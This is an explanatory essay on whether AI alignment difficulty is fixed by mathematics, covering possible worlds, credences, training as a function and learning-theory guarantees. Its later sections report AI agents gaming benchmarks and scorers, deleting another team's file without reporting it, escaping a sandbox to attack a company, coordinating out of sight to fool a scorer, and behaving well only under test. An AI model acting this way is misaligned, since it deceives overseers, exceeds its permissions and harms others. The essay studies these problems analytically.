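# Alignment difficulty as a mathematical fact, and the hard worlds that would then be impossible

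## Easy worlds, hard worlds and the claim that some are impossible

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on many examples and on ratings of its answers, and the developers then test the result. The system may end up with the intended goal, a crude stand-in such as raising *reported* life satisfaction, or some other goal that produces good behaviour during tests. A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system, but the worry is about systems so capable that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Researchers disagree enormously about how hard such mistakes are to avoid.

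People often describe disagreement about alignment difficulty in terms of worlds. In an *easy world*, aligning advanced AI takes little work relative to what people are likely to do; in a *hard world*, it takes a great deal. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a graph of possible difficulties, ranging from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to argue that little evidence so far rules out Apollo-level difficulty, and kept substantial probability on the hard worlds. Hubinger also expects people to succeed if alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine. A reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, disputes even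 that, arguing that governments and developers do not yet take the risk of extinction seriously enough. If so, a problem of that size would not guarantee an easy world, because people might not do the work.

Martin (2023) turned Olah's sketch into a finer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. Martin defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions well enough to contain the risks from unaligned AI. Each level corresponds to the technique that would suffice for "transformative" AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change the world's course.

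| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: scaled-up models do the common-sense version of what their instructions or rewards imply |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate outputs, and training favours the well-rated ones |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from AI models covers cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
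| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which look for signs of deception inside the model |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out beforehand, because experiments would come too late or be unsafe |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning |
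| 10 | Nothing: aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

The scale is ordinal, so level 8 is harder than level 4 but not necessarily twice as hard, and Martin suspects big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Above level 3, the assumption is that a strategically aware system with perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to simulate the raters instead of adopting the intended goal. Above level 7, capabilities arrive so suddenly that none of the methods from lower levels can keep up.

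People then spread their *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, over the levels. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, sketches four such distributions. One, which it associates with many AI labs, peaks at the low levels and keeps a little weight on the very hard ones. Another is flatter, with more weight in the middle, and fits some labs and many organisations that evaluate AI systems. Advocates of a pause in AI development tend to put most of their weight on the hardest levels, and some alignment researchers have two peaks, one easy and one hard. All four look like ordinary probability distributions over ways the world might be, but whether they are depends on what "might" means here.

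### Which worlds are possible

A *possible world* is a complete and consistent way things could have been, so which worlds count as possible depends on the sense of "could". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) calls a proposition necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, and contingent if it is true in some but not all.

Something is physically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, so travelling faster than light is physically impossible. Many philosophers think those laws could have been different, so they count some physically impossible worlds as possible in a wider sense. Logical possibility is the most permissive sense and, on the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only consistency with the laws of logic. Metaphysical possibility is usually placed between these two and concerns what could have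 been the case given what things are. "Gold has atomic number 78" breaks no law of logic, but a substance with that atomic number would be platinum, so on the usual view gold with that atomic number is metaphysically impossible.

Most philosophers think mathematical truths are necessary. A *logical fact* is a truth that logic or mathematics alone fixes, such as 7 × 8 = 56 or the output of a fully specified program. A *contingent fact*, such as which data a company trained on, could have been otherwise. Not knowing a logical fact does not make it contingent. The encyclopedia's example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Either it or its negation is true, and whichever is true is necessary, but there may be no way to find out which.

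"Possible" also has an epistemic sense, as when a detective says that Fred could be the killer. People seem to need this sense when they talk about easy and hard worlds, but the usual philosophical definition is stricter than the detective's. On that definition, a proposition is possible for someone only if ideal reasoning from their evidence, free of all cognitive limits, would not rule it out. An ideal reasoner can do any finite calculation, so a wrong answer to a long sum is epistemically impossible even for a person who doesn't know the right answer.

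These senses are easy to confuse. Remmelt (2025), in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, complained that researchers tend to assert solvability in a single sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and asked them to explain it in full. One respondent said that a thing is possible in principle if it lies "in the space of possible mathematical things", whether or not humans can find it. When asked whether this meant physically possible, the respondent settled on the much narrower claim that it could run on a computer in the physical world.

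A second respondent defined "solvable in principle" as "there are possible worlds where alignment is solved", counting every world consistent with the laws of logic as possible. As an example, the respondent supposed that people would have solved alignment if and only if nobody had assassinated Abraham Lincoln in 1865. People in 2024 then could not solve it, though it would be solvable in principle. Remmelt pointed out that this might only mean that solvability depends on the path history took, and asked whether the respondent meant that some physically possible arrangement of atoms would amount to an aligned system, even if no history leads there. The respondent roughly agreed, but replaced "physically possible" with "metaphysically/logically possible".

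So the one phrase had covered what people can reach from here, what physics permits and what logic permits. Once these senses are separated, the Lincoln example poses no problem. A world in which Lincoln lives differs from ours in a contingent fact, and a century and a half later it may have different researchers, computers and training data, but its mathematics is the same. If alignment is easier there, its people are using a method that would also work here, if anyone here had it and the means to carry it out. It would be much stranger to suggest a world where Booth fires, every later event happens just as it did, and people run the same programs on the same data but get different results.

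People can describe both easy and hard worlds in some detail without running into a contradiction, but under the definition by consistency, this is weak evidence at best that both are possible. For example, someone can describe a world in which some very large composite number is prime, and nobody may notice the contradiction until someone finds a factor.

### The argument

The case for saying that some of these worlds were never possible has three steps.

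1. Given a training recipe (the architecture, algorithm, objective and settings), the data and the random seed, mathematics fixes what comes out.
2. Mathematics is the same in every possible world.
3. So a world that matches ours in every contingent fact but differs in how hard alignment is, is impossible.

The first step relies on training being a deterministic calculation. A computer generates all the "random" choices in training from a number called the random seed, so once someone has chosen the seed, this long calculation has only one correct result. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* comes close to saying this. According to the article, once we fix an architecture, a combination of training data and feedback, and a set of tasks, including the situations in which the system will meet them, it is "a matter of logical necessity" whether the system does the tasks as intended, games the specification,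 develops a deceptive goal or simply fails.

Large training runs do not repeat exactly, even with the same seed, because many chips work in parallel and tiny rounding differences depend on which chip finishes first. But the order in which the chips finish is another contingent fact, and once the description includes it, the calculation is fixed again. The same is true of the inputs the system receives after release.

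The second step is the common view of mathematics, but some philosophers hold that statements like the continuum hypothesis have no determinate truth value. Their doubt matters little for a training run, which is a finite calculation, because ordinary arithmetic determines the result of any finite calculation. It matters more for claims about every possible design, such as level 10 of Martin's scale.

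The argument needs one more assumption, that difficulty depends only on contingent and mathematical facts. This seems right, because how hard alignment is depends on which recipes and kinds of feedback yield aligned systems, and on what people know, can afford and are inclined to try. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* includes both kinds of fact. It looks for basic propositions in computer science that, if true, would be ultimately responsible for the difficulty, and these don't depend on contingent facts. But one of its grades of difficulty is the case where dozens or hundreds of groups could afford to build a powerful system without bothering about safety, which is clearly contingent. The argument doesn't depend on how much of the difficulty comes from each kind of fact.

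The argument rules out only a world that matches ours in every contingent respect but differs in how hard alignment is. It doesn't show that hard worlds in general are impossible, and worlds with more cautious companies or different architectures may well be possible and easier than ours. It also doesn't settle how hard alignment is in our world. If alignment is hard here, an otherwise identical world where it is easy would contradict a mathematical truth, and if it is easy here, the same applies to an otherwise identical hard world. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore accept every step and still disagree. Calling the difficulty mathematical is no reason for pessimism, because if alignment is easy, that is also a necessary truth.

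### The trouble with a 40% credence

Suppose someone accepts all this and still says that, taking the contingent facts as they are, there is a 40% probability that alignment is hard. Standard probability theory has no room for that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms. Write Ω for the set of all possibilities, and treat a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Credences Cr must then satisfy:

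- Cr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A;
- Cr(Ω) = 1;
- Cr(A ∪ B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

A logical truth holds in every possibility, so as a set it is Ω and its credence is 1. Its negation must have credence 0, because the two credences sum to 1. Let H be the statement "if the contingent facts are exactly as they are, alignment is hard". By the argument above, H is true in all possible worlds or in none. Its probability is therefore 1 or 0, so giving it a credence of 40% is a mistake.

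The trillionth digit of pi gives the same result without the complications of AI. A person who has neither looked it up nor calculated it would sensibly give each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10. But the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the other nine, so the person would have to know the answer already to comply. Philosophers call this demand *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one believes. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty with a bet on a remote digit of pi, where the theory would have the bettor compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking called the problem "entirely general", which seems right. It also applies to Level 10 of the difficulty scale. The claim "Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle"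 has no contingent part, so anyone who gives it a credence of 5% violates the axioms, whatever they believe about training runs.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms gives odd results here. It relies on *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, so they will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. They spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens, which is clearly a mistake. The person with credence 1/10 in each digit will pay $10 for a bet that wins $100 if the trillionth digit is 7. If it is some other digit, they lose $10 in every possible world. This also meets the definition of a guaranteed loss, although it looks like an ordinary losing bet, and a bookmaker who had not calculated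 the digit could not have set it up on purpose.

Perhaps the 40% is an objective chance rather than a degree of belief in H, so that if history were rerun many times, alignment would turn out hard in four runs out of ten. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) distinguishes chance from credence with the example of a city council vote. In one version, the councillors are undecided, and a campaigner gives even odds that a bill will pass. In the other, the mayor has already taken a firm position that most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what it is and again gives even odds. The credence is the same, but the second vote is much closer to settled. Likewise, Forethought notes that a 50% credence in humanity's survival does not imply that humanity survives in half of all reruns.

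A logical fact has an objective chance of 0 or 1, whatever credence a person gives it. However often history runs again, the trillionth digit of pi comes out the same, and so does H. A person with a 40% credence in H expects, on average, 40% of the re-runs to be hard, but that average combines a 40% credence that all of them are hard with a 60% credence that none are (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0%). They are certain that the true share is not 40%. The 40% therefore can't be an objective chance. It has to be a credence, and as a credence it violates the axioms.

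Yet careful people do hold credences like this, and revise them by thinking. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers had had the data for at least fifty years, so Einstein made no new observation, but the calculation rightly made him more confident in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case as a problem for the rule that credences should change only on new evidence. It is equally a problem for logical omniscience, because a reasoner who was certain of all logical consequences from the start would have learned nothing from the derivation.

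One defence of the axioms is that they describe an ideal worth striving for, even if no human can reach it, but this ideal doesn't help a person at 40% who can't tell whether the right credence is 0 or 1. By that person's own estimate, guessing would make things worse. If the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from the truth (1 if H is true, 0 if it is false), then staying at 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Jumping to 0 raises that to 0.40, and jumping to 1 raises it to 0.60, even though one of these is the credence the axioms require.

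## Which parts of alignment difficulty are mathematical and which are contingent

A 40% credence that alignment will turn out hard conflicts with the probability axioms only if some of the uncertainty is about mathematics. Someone who could do any calculation instantly would still not know which companies will build the most capable systems or what data they will use, and might have a credence of 40% for that reason alone. How far ordinary estimates conflict with the axioms therefore depends on how much of the difficulty is mathematical. To judge that, we need to examine more closely the first step of the argument for impossible worlds, the claim that mathematics fixes the result of training.

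### Training as a function

Think of training as a function with three inputs:

f(recipe, data, seed) = system

The function f takes a training recipe, data and a seed, and returns the list of numbers that make up the trained model. Its value for any given inputs is a logical fact, although computing it may take thousands of chips months. Which inputs people use is contingent. People in another possible world might choose different ones, but the function would be the same.

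"Data" has to cover everything that enters training from outside. When people rate a model's answers during training, they rate the answers of a half-trained model, so the data set is not complete when the run begins. We can treat the full record of their ratings as the data, and f then has a definite value. But with a different seed the model would have given other answers, and how the same people would have rated those is a fact about the people that the record doesn't contain. By contrast, a chess program that learns only by playing against itself takes in nothing from outside except the rules, so its strength after a million games, given its recipe and seed, is a purely logical fact.

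f has a definite value, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and can forecast the model's average error, but unlike chemists they don't know the product's exact properties in advance. One reason is that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Theorems about learning constrain which of these networks training tends to find, but for a large model the only known way to get the value of f is to run the training. Even then, the developer has billions of numbers without a description of the system's goals.

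According to the same paper, most current alignment methods work by changing the data. Instruction tuning adds examples of tasks with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adds people's preferences. So developers try to align a system mainly by adjusting a contingent input to a function they can't change.

The function also doesn't determine whether the system is aligned, since what people want is contingent. The same list of numbers could be aligned with one person's wishes and badly misaligned with another's. Whether a system has the property people hope for, P, depends on the system, on what people want, and usually on the situations it encounters after release.

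*Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode, illustrates how much those situations can matter. Kouremetis gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models often looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing equipment. An explicit list of prohibited behaviours, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models weren't retrained, so each model's value of f stayed the same throughout. However, four of the models cheated more under stronger instructions.

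The mathematical part of alignment difficulty therefore consists of conditionals:

*If developers use this recipe, this data and this seed, people want these things, and the system meets these situations, then it has P.*

A conditional like this is necessarily true if it is true at all, provided that the "if" part is complete. The unconditional claim, that the system people build will have P, is contingent, because people could have built something else. The two claims are easy to confuse. If a raffle ticket has the number 91, its number must be composite, since 91 = 7 × 13, but that doesn't mean the ticket had to have a composite number.

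So the first step of the argument holds, though it establishes less than the phrase "alignment difficulty is mathematical" suggests. The result that follows from each set of inputs is a mathematical fact, but which inputs people end up with depends on history.

### What "hard" leaves out

"Alignment is hard" isn't a claim about one row of the table. It says that people could try many things and that none of the affordable ones would work. With a budget B, it comes to something like this:

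*For every recipe R and data set D that cost at most B together, f(R, D, s) lacks P for most seeds s.*

People usually leave B, P and the range of available data unstated, though changing any of them can change whether the claim is true. A larger budget can make a hard problem easy but never the reverse, because everything possible with the smaller budget is still possible. A more demanding P has the opposite effect. In Kouremetis's baseline test, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so an evaluator who wants honest solutions faces a harder problem than one who only wants passes. A world whose people had never written down their moral disagreements would have the same f as ours but less data to put into it.

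Two people who disagree about whether alignment is hard may therefore agree about every value of f. One may be thinking of a company that spends a few per cent of its budget on safety, while the other is thinking of a decade-long international project. Or one may want a chatbot that follows instructions, while the other wants a system that people could safely trust with irreversible power.

The formula has a flaw, though. Suppose that at least one aligned system of a given size exists among all the possible lists of numbers. Then there is a "recipe" that ignores its data and simply writes that list to a disk, which takes almost no resources. Taken literally, the formula would count alignment as easy whenever it is possible at all. This is no help, because nobody knows which list to write. The formula has to include the work of finding a recipe and recognising that it has worked, and that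 work depends on who is looking, what they already know and what they think to try. Much of what people mean by difficulty is probably the difficulty of this search.

The number of attempts matters too. James Faville, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a future in which AI progress slows but developers continue to do training runs of about the same sophistication. Each run has a tiny chance of producing a "gradient hacker", a model that manipulates its own training, that is capable of taking over. If developers never stop, they eventually get one. For example, using invented numbers, if one random seed in a thousand leads to disaster, a single run has a 0.1% chance of disaster, but a thousand runs have a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one. So with the same recipe and the same mathematics, alignment could be easy if developers train one such system and hard if they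 train thousands.

### Two kinds of hard world

A hard world can differ from an easy one in its history or in its mathematics. For example, suppose developers know of two alignment methods. One needs 1,000 units of resources and is certain to work. The other needs 10 units, and whether it works is an unsolved mathematical question about f. Developers will devote either 100 units or only 1 to alignment, depending on politics and competition.

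| | The cheap method works | The cheap method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers spend 100 units** | Easy | Hard |
| **Developers spend 1 unit** | Hard | Hard |

Suppose that the cheap method works and that developers will spend 100 units, so the top left cell is the actual world. The world below it is hard but possible, because it has the same mathematics as ours and differs in how much its developers will spend. The top right world has the same developers, budgets and data as ours, but it is impossible because a calculation has a different answer there than it has here. The bottom right world is impossible for the same reason, although its history also differs from ours.

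If the cheap method actually fails, the whole left column is impossible instead, including the table's only easy world. Either way, the impossible column is the one whose mathematics is false. Arguments from the necessity of mathematics can't rule out a world that is hard because developers spent too little.

Someone thinks it 60% likely that developers will spend 100 units and, independently, 70% likely that the cheap method works. Their credence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in an easy world and 0.58 in a hard one. An ideal reasoner who was equally unsure about the developers would already know whether the cheap method works, so their credence in a hard world would be 0.40 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The first person's 0.58 is the weighted average of these two values (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1), and the ideal reasoner would never hold it. But if the cheap method works, the ideal reasoner still has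 a 0.40 credence in a hard world, which doesn't conflict with the axioms.

Actual forecasts rarely divide neatly into mathematical and contingent parts. For example, human feedback might fail on the most capable systems because a company rushes its raters and they become careless, in which case better-paid raters would help. Or it might fail because training on careful, honest ratings still produces a system that has only learned to predict the raters. A given level of Martin's scale could be the right one for either reason. A person who puts 30% on the harder levels has usually not said how much of that 30% is about people and how much is about f, and may not have considered the question.

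One way to separate the mathematical and contingent parts of someone's uncertainty about alignment difficulty is to ask them what would have to change to make the problem easy. If they name a law, a larger budget, a better data set or more cautious executives, their uncertainty is at least partly about history. If they say the outcome could still go either way even if all of those stayed the same, the rest of their uncertainty must be about mathematics.

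A world can be logically possible but practically out of reach. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that success or failure is already "grossly overdetermined" from the present. If so, almost all Everett branches from today (the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) would end the same way. Matolcsi quotes this guess in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and answers that, for the purpose at hand, one could count branches from 200 years ago instead of today.

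Which worlds are possible also depends on the starting point. Two centuries ago, history could still have led to very different companies, computers and governments. Many of those worlds can no longer develop from the present, even though no mathematical truth excludes them. In an argument about whether civilisations that succeed could bargain on behalf of those that fail, Soares gives the example of a humanity that is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. All 75 go the right way in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, or roughly 1 in 40 billion trillion. For most purposes that is as good as zero, but such a world is still possible, whereas a world with false arithmetic is not. If people had started work earlier, they might have needed only 5 coincidences, but they could not have changed a value of f.

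### From a civilisation's history to the AI it deploys

Faville, in a reply to Soares, divided the competence of a civilisation along much the same line. Soares had tied a civilisation's competence closely to its members' basic reasoning abilities. Faville suggested treating competence, relative to the demands of alignment, as a function of two variables:

- physical facts about the civilisation's history, meaning the arrangement of its atoms;
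- logical facts, beyond those that people can currently work out, about what sort of AI a civilisation with such a history is likely to deploy.

Faville thought that a civilisation's history and the logical facts needed to interpret it would each be uninformative alone, but together would come close to settling whether the civilisation solves alignment. An agent could know our whole history up to today and still not know how things turn out, because it hasn't worked out those logical facts. Faville wrote that learning them would be "pretty analogous" to learning a digit of pi.

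The training function f takes a recipe as given, while Faville's logical facts connect a whole society to the system it releases, so they also cover which recipes its researchers would think of and whether its managers would listen to a warning. This seems closer to the question people usually have in mind, since much of the difficulty lies in finding a good recipe. But it is also much harder to state exactly. Engineers routinely calculate f, whereas the corresponding calculation for a civilisation would be a simulation of its future from a complete physical description, and even that would give only probabilities if physics is indeterministic. Faville allows for this by referring to the AI that certain types of civilisation are "likely" to deploy.

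Faville's claim that neither variable is informative alone seems too strong. If a theorem showed that no system above a certain level of capability could be aligned, we would know that every civilisation that builds one will have a misaligned system, whatever its history. We also know, without any deep mathematics, that a civilisation that never builds advanced AI will not deploy a misaligned one. The claim is more plausible for the cases in between, where people build powerful systems with some care, using methods that might or might not be good enough. Our own case looks like one of these. The physical facts about it so far are largely available to anyone who looks, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement between well-informed people is about logical facts, though they also disagree about what governments and companies will do next.

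### How much behaviour varies under the same mathematics

Current systems provide some evidence of how much depends on the contingent inputs. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating, or "reward hacking", includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

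| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

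The same laws of learning held in all of these training runs, so the difference in results must come from what the developers put in. Which company did the training doesn't fully explain it, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The results also refute a general claim such as "no affordable recipe gives an agent that cheats in fewer than 5% of such runs", since one counterexample is enough. The 62.8% result doesn't refute the claim that alignment is easy, because it came from one set of inputs, and alignment could still be easy for anyone who chooses better ones.

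We can't tell from Gray Swan's comparison which inputs made the difference, because the models differ in size, architecture, data and much else at once. Experiments that change only the data are more useful for that. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make models dishonest in areas unrelated to the bad examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar effect, using 8,993 model-written tasks in which the harm from cheating varies. Further training on cheating that did only minor harm led to a large increase in successful cheating beyond those tasks. In both cases the change was small and contingent, but it is a fact about f that the given recipe and data produce a broad effect rather than a narrow one.

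We can't infer much from this about systems far more capable than the ones Gray Swan tested. The claim that worries pessimists is about recipes for such systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra isn't one of them. There could be a recipe that needs few resources for a model that rarely cheats on office tasks, but no feasible recipe for a vastly superhuman system that rarely cheats at anything, because the two claims concern different parts of the same function.

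A low rate of cheating may also mean less as systems improve. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they don't cheat more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also have a low rate.

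Results can change with the setting as well as with capability. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. This happened months before GPT-6.2 came out, so it doesn't contradict the 0.8%. But an average over separate runs of 25 scenarios is a poor guide to what a thousand agents do when they can communicate.

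## What learning theory settles about the goals a trained system acquires

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when success on some examples carries over to new ones. Its theorems hold in every possible world, so a theorem that training always produces the intended goal would make many hard worlds impossible, and a theorem that it never does would do the same for many easy worlds. Nobody has proved anything like that. Existing theorems do refute some popular arguments from both optimists and pessimists, and they help identify the unproved facts about learning on which the two sides disagree.

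### Why training data are never enough

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version of the *no-free-lunch theorem* by counting. Suppose a learner has to find the rule that assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. There are kⁿ possible rules, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit after the learner has seen the correct outputs for m inputs. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the remaining rules give each possible output, so the data don't favour any output over the others.

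Their example uses the numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, with about 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But taking the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits the observations, and gives f(0) = 9. Nothing in the data favors the plainer rule, though preferring it seems reasonable. That preference is an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well.

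The same is true of goals. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but not after release. Ebtekar and colleagues call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so training a system on safe responses is equally training it on saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by creating a situation where such a condition fails.

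None of this makes alignment hard, because the theorem applies just as much to recognising cats in photographs, which trained networks do very well. It is also consistent with training being deterministic, because the training recipe has an inductive bias. But it does imply that any prediction about a system's goals relies on a claim about inductive bias, whether or not the person making the prediction has noticed. Without such a claim, nobody can deduce from a million examples of good behaviour in training that a system will behave well after release, or deduce that it will behave badly because bad goals would have fitted the same examples.

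### Where a good bias could come from

A bias's success on past problems doesn't by itself show that it will work on the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to the choice of bias. If each past problem is one observation and the next problem is an unseen input, every possible rule for the next problem fits the past equally well. The same holds for evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with some rule for the 19 numbers, and suppose that only those that answer correctly survive each day's test. If every rule is equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the creatures that survive the first three days will survive the fourth, which is no better than chance. For the survivors to do better, some rules must have been more common from the beginning.

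Their own proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that treats every possible computer program as a predictor and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit halving the weight. A familiar objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. They therefore measure length relative to everything the predictor can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone with a copy on the shelf, the title is enough to specify it. They then prove that, for any data and any rival predictor,

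extra loss compared with the rival ≤ information about the data that only the rival's code contains + a small constant.

They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information. A rival can therefore do much better only if someone has, in effect, given it some of the answers.

This is a good reason to prefer short programs, but it only compares predictors with one another. The three researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It also covers just one way of scoring predictions, and no computer can run the method exactly. For alignment, it matters more whether real networks have a similar bias, but the evidence on that is incomplete. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with randomly chosen weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. It is still unknown whether this extends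 to a preference for short programs in general, or to networks trained in the usual way.

Even a strong preference for short programs wouldn't determine whether a system turns out safe or saferous. A program that specifies "saferous" needs everything that "safe" needs, plus a description of E. If that description takes 50 extra bits, the bias favours "safe" by about a quadrillion to one. But a system that has already learned to tell tests from real use may need only five bits to refer to the difference, which would reduce the odds to 32 to 1. There may also be several conditions like E.

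### What a PAC guarantee covers

Stronger guarantees are possible once the learner commits to a limited set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class, H. The classic ones are *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, guarantees. Suppose that H is finite and contains at least one rule that makes no mistakes. The learner sees m independent examples from one distribution and picks any rule in H that gets them all right. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution, provided that

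m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets m examples in a row right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

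For example, let H contain 2²⁰ (about a million) rules, and suppose we want 95% confidence that the error is at most 1%. Then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00, so the learner needs 16.86/0.01, or about 1,690 examples. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and the same guarantee would need about 1.1 trillion independent examples. More refined bounds exist, but Ebtekar and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks. A small class needs fewer examples, but it may contain no good rule, and learning theory doesn't determine which small class the developer should choose.

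The guarantee fails when the distribution changes. The proof relies on every example having at least an ε chance of exposing a bad rule, which holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases that matter later. Suppose a rule fails only in one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of the training distribution. Its error rate is then 1%, which meets the standard. If that situation makes up half of all cases after release, the error rate rises to 50%. If the situation never occurs in training, no number of examples will expose the mistake, so a dangerous system could pass every test. Developers can't safely include in training some of the situations that worry pessimists most, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

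### Generalising across requirements

A PAC guarantee also takes for granted that the developer is measuring the right thing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to bring this problem within learning theory. They define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the *proxy* that developers use in its place. In their framework, *Aligned-PAC*, a developer writes many proxies, each covering one aspect of what people want. A proxy has three parts:

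- a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly the system does;
- a distribution D of situations;
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is still acceptable.

The proxies themselves come from a distribution T, and the aim is to find a system h that minimises the probability of violating a randomly chosen requirement:

P[average loss of h under ℓ and D > τ], with (ℓ, D, τ) chosen at random from T.

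Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Model A predicts human driving slightly better on wide, empty roads, while model B is much better at avoiding hazards. Hazards are so rare that A can have the better average score even if it is far more likely to hit something. If the model must also meet a separate requirement for avoiding hazards, A fails, however well it does on empty roads.

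Sample complexity is the total number of examples a learner needs, and *proxy complexity* is the number of requirements. A developer who trains a system on 50 requirements wants to know whether it will also meet requirements nobody wrote down.

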